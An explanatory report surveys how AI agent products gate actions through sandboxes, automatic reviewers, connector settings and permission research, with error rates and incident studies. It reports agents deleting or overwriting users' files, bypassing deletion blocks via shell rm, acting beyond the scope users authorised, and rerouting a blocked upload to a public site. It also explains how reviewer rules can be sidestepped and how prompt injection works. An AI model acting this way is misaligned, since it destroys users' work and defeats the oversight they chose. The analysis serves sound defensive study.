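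Files inside the boundary have much less protection. The agent can overwrite or delete any project file it has permission to change. It can also use any passwords or access keys the user has put inside the boundary.

The same limits apply when the boundary is a whole container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so it advises doing this only with trusted projects. Anthropic recommends containers without internet access, which would prevent this, but the example repair needs the internet to download its missing package and push the fix. Once the programmer allows network access and supplies a key for the shared repository, the container can't stop a bad push.

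Claude Code's built-in sandbox also doesn't cover local servers that connect the agent to other services, hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain points) or mods. Soldani adds that Claude Code may retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the permission mode. In bypass mode the retry normally needs no approval from the user, so the mode can weaken the sandbox as well as remove the prompts. Users who rely on isolation while the agent runs unattended are safer running the whole agent in a separate container or virtual machine.

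Sandboxes also interfere with ordinary work, a problem Zhong and colleagues found in 41 of the reports they studied. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. The products then gave users the option to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after repeated prompts some users turned the sandbox off altogether.

### A study of 290 damage reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex 61, Cursor 37, Gemini 32 and Copilot 28. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all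 290, and reviewed its work.

The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. The other 83 describe weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. The study attributes this mainly to YOLO mode, whose risk users accept because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. At least six reports involved both problems, since the two counts add up to 111.

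These counts overlap with those for other causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218. A prompt would therefore not necessarily have saved the files in the auto-approved cases, since the user might have approved the action anyway.

Among the 207 incidents and attacks, overwriting was the most common operation (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets (17%). Harm extended beyond the project in 42%. Of the cases where the reports made clear how much could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, either total or partial, and 31% were easy to repair.

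None of this gives a rate of harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Auto-approval appears in 80 of 290 reports, or 28%, but whether that is a lot depends on how common auto-approval is. Let *q* be the share of all sessions that ran with it. If every report stood for one harmful session, and people were equally likely to report harm under either arrangement, the relative risk would be

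(80 / *q*) ÷ (210 / (1 − *q*))

The 290 reports alone don't show whether sessions with auto-approval are more likely to end in a report than other sessions, because that depends on what share of sessions used it. Auto-approval sessions would be about 3.4 times as likely to end in a report if a tenth of sessions used it, but only about 0.4 times as likely if half did.

The assumption of equal reporting is doubtful too. A person who finds an empty folder may post about it, while a stolen key can go unnoticed. The counts for each product also reflect how many people use it and where they complain. The study is good evidence about how agents damage files, including with confirmations off, but it can't show how much more dangerous bypass mode is.

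### Two cases of lost files

In a forum post republished as *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reports losing files on 7 March 2026 while running Codex with GPT-5.4 in Full Access on Windows 11. The open project suddenly appeared empty, and files had also disappeared from the desktop and several other project folders. This is one person's account, and it does not establish which command deleted the files.

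Codex's default settings would probably have limited the damage. The agent would have needed approval to change anything on the desktop or in the other projects, and someone working on a single project might well have questioned a request to delete files there. The defaults might not have prevented the deletions inside the open project, because Codex can run commands there without asking.

Zhong and colleagues report that a Cursor user turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A prompt listing the files could plausibly have prevented this if the agent had used the tool that the setting covers. In other reports, agents got around deletion blocks by running `rm` in the shell. The user would also have had to keep reading the prompts through a long run of legitimate requests to delete duplicates. Turning the protection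 back on after the clean-up would have been easier, and Kiro recommends the same precaution for trust-all.

### Running first and reviewing later

In both cases the user lost files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, and a sandbox doesn't prevent that kind of loss. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, to address this problem. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can undo a mistake. By default, it still requires the user's approval before a command reads from their home folder, because reading a secret can't be undone.

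The researchers gave agents using YoloFS 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, so the agents left them in place for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), with fewer interruptions.

The user still has to read the final list of changes carefully enough to spot a bad one. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't undo a `git push`.

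## How does an automatic reviewer decide in the user's place?

In Manual mode, the user has to stop a bad `git push` before it runs. Automatic review gives that job to a second model. Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and Kiro's "Approve for me" all work this way, but they send different actions to the reviewer and respond differently when it rejects one.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

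Claude Code puts each action through up to three steps, in a fixed order, and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. The user's and the organisation's allow, ask and deny rules.
2. Built-in permissions. Read-only actions run, and so do edits to files in the working directory.
3. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It gets everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.

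Edits in the project skip the reviewer because version control lets the programmer check them later, and a review would only slow the agent down.

Some actions reach the reviewer even when the user has set a rule for them. A write to a protected folder such as `.git` goes to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches it. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for `git push` matches only commands that begin with those words. If the agent writes `git -C <dir> push`, which names the folder first, the rule doesn't apply and the reviewer decides instead of the user.

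### Why auto mode suspends broad allow rules

Allow rules apply before the reviewer, so a rule like `Bash(python:*)` would let every Python program skip it. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules when a session enters auto mode. These include rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter, or a package manager's "run" commands. The settings file does not change, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

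A broad rule also does more damage in auto mode than in Manual mode, where it removes a prompt that a tired user might have approved anyway. In auto mode it would remove a check that requires no attention from the user, and would do so for the commands most capable of causing harm. Anthropic concedes that its list of suspended rules will always be incomplete.

Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, so the project's test script still runs unreviewed. A narrow rule can also let through a flag or file path that whoever wrote it never considered. Users who want the reviewer to see nearly every shell command can turn on `classifyAllShell`, which suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

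### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer bases its decision on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of the tool calls because they could contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

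Removing the results hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to get better protection against prompt injection.

The company has since added the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, to what the reviewer reads. Claude Code now also runs `git status` itself before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, and shows the reviewer whether there is any work to lose.

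The reviewer is instructed to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks. This partly fixes the weakness of text rules, which treat `python tools/report.py` as the same command whatever the file contains. If the agent wrote `report.py` earlier in the session, the reviewer can take its contents into account, because they appear in the tool call that wrote the file. If the file was already in the project, the reviewer normally sees only its name.

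### Block rules, exceptions and explicit requests

The reviewer follows a fixed set of instructions with slots for policy: which places to trust, what to block, and what to exempt. The entries are ordinary prose. In March 2026 there were more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data for good or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from unknown projects
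- getting around reviews or interfering with other people's work

The default list in Anthropic's current documentation has more than forty entries. Some are very specific, such as disabling a test that guards a security feature or using a wildcard to delete files from a shared temporary folder. The exceptions include installing packages that the project already declares and deleting jobs that the agent created in the same session.

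Anthropic ranks these rules in four tiers. Hard blocks always hold, and the built-in one covers sending private data outside. Soft blocks give way to exceptions, and also to an explicit request from the user. If *H* is the set of actions that hard blocks cover, *B* the set that soft blocks cover, *E* the exceptions, and *U* the actions that the user's messages directly and specifically describe, then the reviewer should block

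*H* ∪ (*B* \ (*E* ∪ *U*))

where the backslash means "except for". The difficult part is deciding what belongs in *U*. The instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they treat "can we fix this?" as a question, which authorises nothing.

In the repair, an exception allows the agent to install the missing package if the project declares it. The push normally runs too. In March, pushing straight to a project's main branch was on the block list, but auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the current repository except those whose names suggest publication, such as `production`. The reviewer still checks what the push contains, but a programmer who asked only for the fix can't count on it to block the push.

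Telling the agent "don't push" helps because the reviewer treats a stated limit as a reason to block. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time it decides, and Claude Code shortens long conversations, so the message may be lost. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

By default, the reviewer trusts only the working directory and the remote copies configured for it when the session started. It treats a company's other repositories and storage as external until someone lists them as trusted, which is a common cause of wrongful blocks. Claude Code ignores such lists in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project can't declare its author's server trustworthy.

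### Two stages and their error rates

The reviewer works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
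|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (about 9) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces wrongful blocks and adds misses. The table shows how good it is at telling the two apart. Of about 850 harmless actions it received, it released about 810, or 95%. For overreach, let *m* be the share of flagged harmful actions that it wrongly releases. Then

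0.066 + (1 − 0.066) × *m* = 0.17

which gives *m* ≈ 0.11. The second stage thus releases nearly all the harmless actions it sees and about one in nine of the harmful ones. Without it, auto mode would block roughly one harmless action in twelve, and few users would put up with that.

The 17% miss rate is far less certain than the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks. With 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the miss rate on cases like these runs from about 9% to 30%. For 40 wrongful blocks in 10,000 actions, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

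The interval accounts only for sampling error. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. It now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, with more context and a longer list of rules, so the March figures describe an older version.

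### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the command would delete something or overwrite a project's history, but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) but hadn't mentioned a force push, the command that overwrites history on the server. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

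A case from the company's incident log shows the difficulty. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, stored on the user's machine, the shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

The reviewer can recognize the danger from the command and some general knowledge, because the command deletes branches from a shared server and colleagues may need them. But it can't tell from the command whether the user agreed to this. The user asked for a clean-up, and deleting branches is a normal way to do one, but the request doesn't specify whether "branches" includes those on the server or those belonging to other people, or how old a branch must be to count as old. The user may know the answers, or may not have thought about them.

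Anthropic's solution is to require specific words. Under the current rules, the same deletion gets different answers depending on what the user wrote:

| The user's message | Does it authorise deleting `old-login` from the server? |
|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | No, the request is too general |
| "You can delete branches" | No, it names the action but not the branch |
| "Delete the branch `old-login` from the server" | Yes |
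| The same message, after which the agent also deletes `old-docs` | Only for `old-login` |

This standard errs on the side of blocking, so a user who did mean the branches on the server has to say so again in more detail. The reviewer also has to apply the standard consistently, and the March misses show that it didn't always do so. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

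*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing consent from poor judgement. The researchers recorded what Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code did on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these, the limit appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output, so a reviewer could only have guessed it.

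The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one component. They reran the same reviewers on the same recorded actions. Miss rates, which varied by product, fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrongful blocks also fell, so the reviewers had not just become stricter.

Those sentences came from the answer key, and real users would write less complete ones. The tasks came from a deliberately ambiguous test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The result is good evidence that reviewers fail when nobody has stated the limits, but it can't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

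Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and it can approve an action that exceeds a stated limit when it does not rate the risk as high. With the scope spelled out, it rated authorisation low for 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of the 16, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was small, limited or reversible. Yang and colleagues conclude that products need a rule for what happens when the two ratings conflict.

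When the user hasn't said what is allowed, the agent has to infer it before the reviewer does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing only the consent declaration from otherwise identical tasks raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1%.

### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets a refusal instead of a result. In most sessions, the only reason given is the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

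A wrongful block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt rather than ending the session. The user sees a notification and can mark the action for a retry in a list of recent refusals. The user can also authorise the action in the next message, in words as specific as those in the table above. To get past a hard block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either number.

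Isolated mistakes would rarely reach these limits. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty mistaken blocks, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if mistakes were independent. But mistakes come in clusters, and according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. The limits mostly catch lasting problems, such as an agent that keeps trying something harmful or a reviewer that hasn't been told the company owns a server.

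The number of refusals is a poor measure of how much harm the reviewer prevents. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reports at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026, and Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode works. At the March error rate, blocking harmless actions by mistake would alone produce the same figure if each session had about 26 harmless actions.

In March, when no user was present to ask, Claude Code ended the run once it reached a limit. It now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue. If the reviewer returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

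### Codex reviews only what would leave the sandbox

Auto-review decides in the user's place only when the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, or use a connected tool that needs approval. It doesn't review what the agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

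In the repair, the reviewer decides whether to allow `npm install` and `git push`, the two commands that Codex would otherwise ask the user about. Codex can still delete the project's source files without review. Auto mode has its reviewer check shell commands that delete files, and its default rules block the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session.

OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. The tool results help when a command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common reviewing procedure across several models. When the permitted scope was stated, the reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and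 4% with them. But tool results also expose the reviewer to the same outside text that might have misled the agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With a tighter sandbox, more actions would go to the reviewer.

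In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. That miss rate can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases and each company chose its own test cases.

OpenAI's instructions after a refusal are much like Anthropic's. The agent should find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask. But Codex counts refusals within a single turn, the stretch of work that follows one user message. After three in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, it aborts the turn. The user can allow one retry of a refused action with the `/approve` command. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

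### Kiro's reviewer can ask the user

Amazon launched Approve for me in Kiro on 10 November 2026. Unlike auto mode, it stays off until the user or the organisation turns it on, and its reviewer can rate an action as unsure as well as safe or unsafe. Kiro runs actions rated safe, blocks those rated unsafe, and asks the user about the rest.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Kiro's Approve for me |
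|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer gets | Actions that rules and built-in permissions leave open | Actions that need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox | Actions that no rule settles |
| Possible answers | Allow, block | Allow, block | Allow, block, ask |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 in a turn | 3 steps in a row |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts | The turn stops | The user gets prompts |

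In Kiro, any deny, ask or allow rule takes precedence over review. File operations outside the project don't go to the reviewer and keep their ordinary prompts. If the reviewer is unavailable, Kiro uses ordinary prompts for everything else too, whereas Claude Code blocks an action when its reviewer gives no decision.

Giri and Raina give examples of each outcome. Kiro adds a line to a project's change log without asking and marks the step "Approved for you". It blocks a command that would turn off the project's git hooks, the checks git runs automatically. After repeated blocks, it asks the user about a command that would display Amazon cloud credentials and includes the reviewer's objection in the prompt.

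In a week of internal use at Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer got the other 30%. The reviewer handled roughly 97% of its share without the user, sent about 2% to the user, and blocked under 1%. It therefore sent the user about 6 of every 1,000 actions overall. The median review took less than a second. These figures come from Amazon's own staff in the feature's first weeks, and they don't measure whether the decisions were right. Amazon's launch post gives no error rates comparable to Anthropic's 0.4% and 17%.

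Being able to ask the user matters most when a request is ambiguous, such as "clean up old branches". A reviewer that can only allow or block has to guess what the user meant. If it guesses wrong, it either lets the agent delete a colleague's work or holds up a legitimate job. In Claude Code, the agent may still ask the user after a block, but auto mode also encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarification. Kiro can show the user the delete command itself. The user knows whether "branches" included the ones on the server, and will catch the mistake if they read the prompt.

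## How do approvals work in browser, desktop and app-connected agents?

Companies that make agents for email, browsers and desktop apps usually attach permissions to a website, folder, application or connected account, each of which covers many different actions. They rarely ask users to approve patterns of text, because the text of an action may not show what it will do. A command that deletes a branch contains the branch's name, but an agent working through a web page may send only a click, and the same click can open a menu on one page and pay for a flight on the next.

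Mistakes are also harder to reverse than in coding, where version control can restore a file such as `auth.ts`. An agent can't take back an email that a customer has already read. Sandboxing doesn't help much. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, explains that isolation limits where the agent's code runs, but that the agent can still act through any connected account.

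The guide divides an agent's tools into read tools, such as those that open an inbox, and write tools, such as those that create an invitation or click on the screen. Write tools do the direct damage, but a prompt injection generally needs both kinds, because the agent has to read an outsider's text and then be able to do something harmful. An agent that can read and send a user's email meets both conditions with one account, since any stranger can email the user.

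### Connected accounts and "Needs approval"

Claude reaches Gmail, Slack and similar services through connectors. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude normally gets the same access as the user. Each connector contains several tools with their own permissions, so drafting an email and sending one can have different settings. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can restrict a connector for everyone, for example by letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it.

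Michael and Roesner tested whether such settings do what their names suggest. In late May and early June 2026 they tried five agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They gave each one a new account and, where the product allowed it, access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They assigned it tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access and tried again.

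Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log labelled the request `approvalRequired: false`. Claude told the researchers that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what the software did. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked first, and the only stricter setting was "Blocked".

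Anthropic now documents similar behaviour in *Get started with Claude Cowork*, which explains that the effect of a tool's setting depends on the permission mode. Auto mode uses automatic review, and Skip is a bypass mode.

| Tool setting | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the reviewer flags it | Runs |
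| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Manual is therefore the only mode in which "Needs approval" guarantees that Claude asks first. To be asked in every mode, a user has to choose "Always ask", a newer setting that Anthropic is still rolling out. It covers a single tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. Choosing "Always allow" for that tool later, in any chat and even on a phone, overrides the setting. A scheduled task that needs the tool may wait for an answer or finish without it.

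"Always allow" is riskier in Auto than in Manual because it usually removes the reviewer's check as well as the user prompt. Claude Code avoids this problem by suspending its broadest allow rules in auto mode. For connectors, Anthropic makes an exception only for tools marked as destructive, such as those that delete data. If an email connector doesn't mark its "send" tool this way and the user has chosen "Always allow", the agent can send emails in Auto without a prompt or a reviewer's check.

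In a shared Slack channel, colleagues can also give Claude tasks, but their requests don't control the user's connectors. Before Claude first uses one of these connectors there, it shows a prompt only the user can see. If the user chooses "Allow", Claude works in auto mode and checks again before posting anything that looks sensitive, according to Anthropic.

### Folders and desktop apps

Michael and Roesner found that Cowork users could let the agent read or delete files in a folder but couldn't withdraw that permission in the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when users reopened them from the history, despite a warning in the app that suggested otherwise. As far as the researchers could tell, users had to change the operating system's permissions or uninstall the app to withdraw it.

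On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. These tasks can reach only the folders the user has connected, and closing the desktop app cuts off access to all of them. Deleting an old task should stop anyone from reopening it with its old permissions.

Neither step disconnects an individual folder, and Anthropic's guide gives no instructions for doing that. According to Anthropic, each new session in a project starts with access to any folder the user has attached to the project.

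Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files, but that protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Claude instead asks before using each application. Anthropic warns that an approved application can open, change or delete files outside the folders the user connected. A link clicked in one application can also open another that the user never approved. A user who connects one folder and then approves a file manager has in effect given Claude access to every file the file manager can reach.

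### Websites

Michael and Roesner found no permissions that users could set for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Users could not approve or forbid actions there, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. In chat mode, every action covered by a permission needed the user's approval, and the researchers found no way to give that approval in advance. These findings describe ChatGPT in May and June 2026.

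The Claude in Chrome browser extension uses per-site permissions. In Manual mode, its Cowork side panel offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Users can see which sites they have approved, revoke any of them and view their permission history. An older version of the panel shows a plan listing the sites Claude would use, and the user approves the whole plan.

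Permission for a whole site is very broad. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes the extension as working through the user's existing logins. On a webmail site, the same permission covers both archiving a message and sending one.

Even on a site the user has chosen to always allow, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Regardless of the user's permissions, Anthropic also prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting emails or files, and following instructions found in emails or web pages. Anthropic's guide does not state whether software enforces these bans or whether they depend on Claude's training, which would make them much less reliable.

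Anthropic's guides are also inconsistent. According to the Chrome guide, Claude never pauses to ask in Skip mode, but the same guide lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including changes to permission settings. The Chrome guide also bans purchases, while the Cowork safety guide advises users to switch to Manual for tasks that involve purchases, so users can't tell from the two guides whether the agent can spend their money.

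In Auto, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot when Claude uses a browser or the computer. Without it, the reviewer often couldn't tell whether a click would land on "Send" or "Archive". However, a screenshot can contain planted instructions, as can the tool results that Claude Code withholds from its reviewer. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot, including anything else that was on the screen.

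### Automatic review as the default

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, from the following week, new sessions in most Claude apps would start in auto mode for users on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless they chose another mode. It had made the same change in Claude Code in August. Enterprise sessions still start in Manual, except in Chrome's Cowork side panel. Users who last chose Manual in a particular app or browser keep it there.

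For people who have never chosen a mode, the new default changes what their old settings do. If someone had set an email tool to "Needs approval" so they could see each message before it went out, the tool will run without an approval prompt once their account moves to Auto, unless the reviewer flags the action.

The default also applies to people who may not think of themselves as agent users. Anthropic has been merging Cowork into ordinary chat since 16 September, according to its *Release notes*, so a conversation that starts with a quick question can turn into a task that uses connected accounts.

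Anthropic's published safety data cover only Claude Code. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it gives no error rates for the reviewer on email or calendars. An outside test included browser tasks, but it ran them in Claude Code with the tester's own browser tools, without the safeguards in Anthropic's extension. Anthropic recommends Manual when a task involves sensitive accounts, an unfamiliar site, or mistakes that would be hard to undo, such as sending a message. Users now have to remember to switch from the default to Manual for those tasks.

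### Research designs for user-set rules

Michael and Roesner compared the five products with 21 research proposals from 2024 to 2026, all of which adapt permissions to the individual user. The same rule often doesn't suit everyone. For example, a company might let its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines' sites. That rule would hinder a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it wouldn't protect someone who never wants to share a passport number.

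Their taxonomy breaks each design into three steps and orders the options by how much control the user has.

| Step | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a rule | The user can't state one | Plain language, security labels, fixed choices, structured rules | The user can write any program as a rule |
| Turning it into a policy | An AI model predicts the policy | A model or ordinary software translates the user's rule | The system uses the rule exactly as written |
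| Checking actions | The system relies on the agent to comply | An AI reviewer, AI-written code or ordinary software checks | The user decides each time |

Six of the proposals accept rules in plain language, and five predict the policy without asking for any. Another five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", as Claude, Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode do. (One design appears in two of these groups.)

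Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals: little work for the user (addressed by twelve), precisely defined rules (eleven) and enforcement that gives the same answer every time (twelve). None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial products generally did better on this, despite the problem with Cowork's folders. The survey classifies the designs but does not test how well they protect users.

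### AC4A: permissions over a tree of resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), short for "Access Control for Agents", is one of the two proposals that came closest to combining the three qualities. (Grossman also gave early feedback on the survey.) In AC4A, a permission consists of a resource and an action, such as June 2026 in the user's calendar and "read". The application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so permission for a month covers every day in it.

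When the agent makes a request, the application works out which resources and actions it needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has already granted. Let *N* be the resources needed for one type of action, and *h*₁, *h*₂, … *h*ₙ the resources the user has granted for that same action. AC4A starts with *R*₀ = *N* and computes

*R*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ₋₁ \ *h*ᵢ

for each grant in turn. The request goes ahead only if nothing remains at the end, so that *R*ₙ = ∅. A request that involves several types of action has to pass this check for each of them.

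Suppose the user has granted one permission, to read June 2026. The first, second and last requests below come from the researchers' demonstration. The third, which spans two months, is an added example handled by the same procedure.

| Request | Permission needed | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find free time in June | Read June | Nothing | Runs |
| Find free time in July | Read July | Read July | Refused |
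| List events in June and July | Read June and July | Read July | Refused |
| Add an event on 29 June | Create on 29 June | Create on 29 June | Refused |

After a refusal, the dashboard shows the user which part of the request existing permissions don't cover. For the third request, the user would see that only July is missing and could grant access to that month without granting access to the whole calendar.

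The same permissions apply when the agent uses a website. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. In Outlook's calendar, the file links the "Save" button to permission to write to the date in the event form. This addresses the problem that a click can have different effects on different pages. In a demonstration on the travel site Expedia, the agent could search for flights once the user allowed it to read them. It needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the user's credit card details.

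Attaching permissions to resources also avoids a weakness of Claude's "Always ask" setting, which covers one tool and may leave the same information available through another. If the user hasn't granted access to July, AC4A should block it in any tool or page that the application has mapped correctly.

AC4A lets the user choose how the agent responds to a refusal:

- **Ask:** The agent asks the user for the missing permission.
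- **Skip:** The agent suggests a way around the resource or asks how to proceed. Claude's Skip mode, by contrast, skips the approvals.
- **Infer:** A model works out which permission is missing, and the user has to approve it before it takes effect.
- **YOLO:** A model works out the permission and grants it, and the agent tries again until it succeeds.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes if the user creates the permissions by hand. Infer and YOLO rely on a model that a prompt injection could manipulate. In YOLO, no user checks its work, and the researchers write that the mode offers no security beyond its log.

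The biggest practical obstacle is that someone has to write and maintain the mapping between applications and resources. The researchers wrote one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. A mistake in the mapping can block legitimate work or expose something the user wanted to protect, and the agent can still see any part of a page that nobody has mapped.

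Permissions in AC4A also last until the user removes them. If the user grants write access to a date so the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later delete a different meeting on that date. Users cannot yet set a simple spending limit, such as allowing checkout only below $200.

The researchers chose the requests that AC4A blocked in the demonstrations. They didn't measure how often it would interrupt people in ordinary use, or whether people would choose sensible permissions for themselves.

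## How many people pre-approve actions or switch confirmations off?

In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of its interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published both figures in August, in a post announcing auto mode as the new default. Amazon published fewer figures for Kiro in November, in its launch post for "Approve for me". Both companies argued that users had tired of approval prompts and needed an automatic reviewer.

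The user population behind these figures is changing quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in which 59% did in April 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Many users at any given time are therefore beginners, who treat prompts differently from people with hundreds of sessions of experience.

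### Users, sessions and prompts

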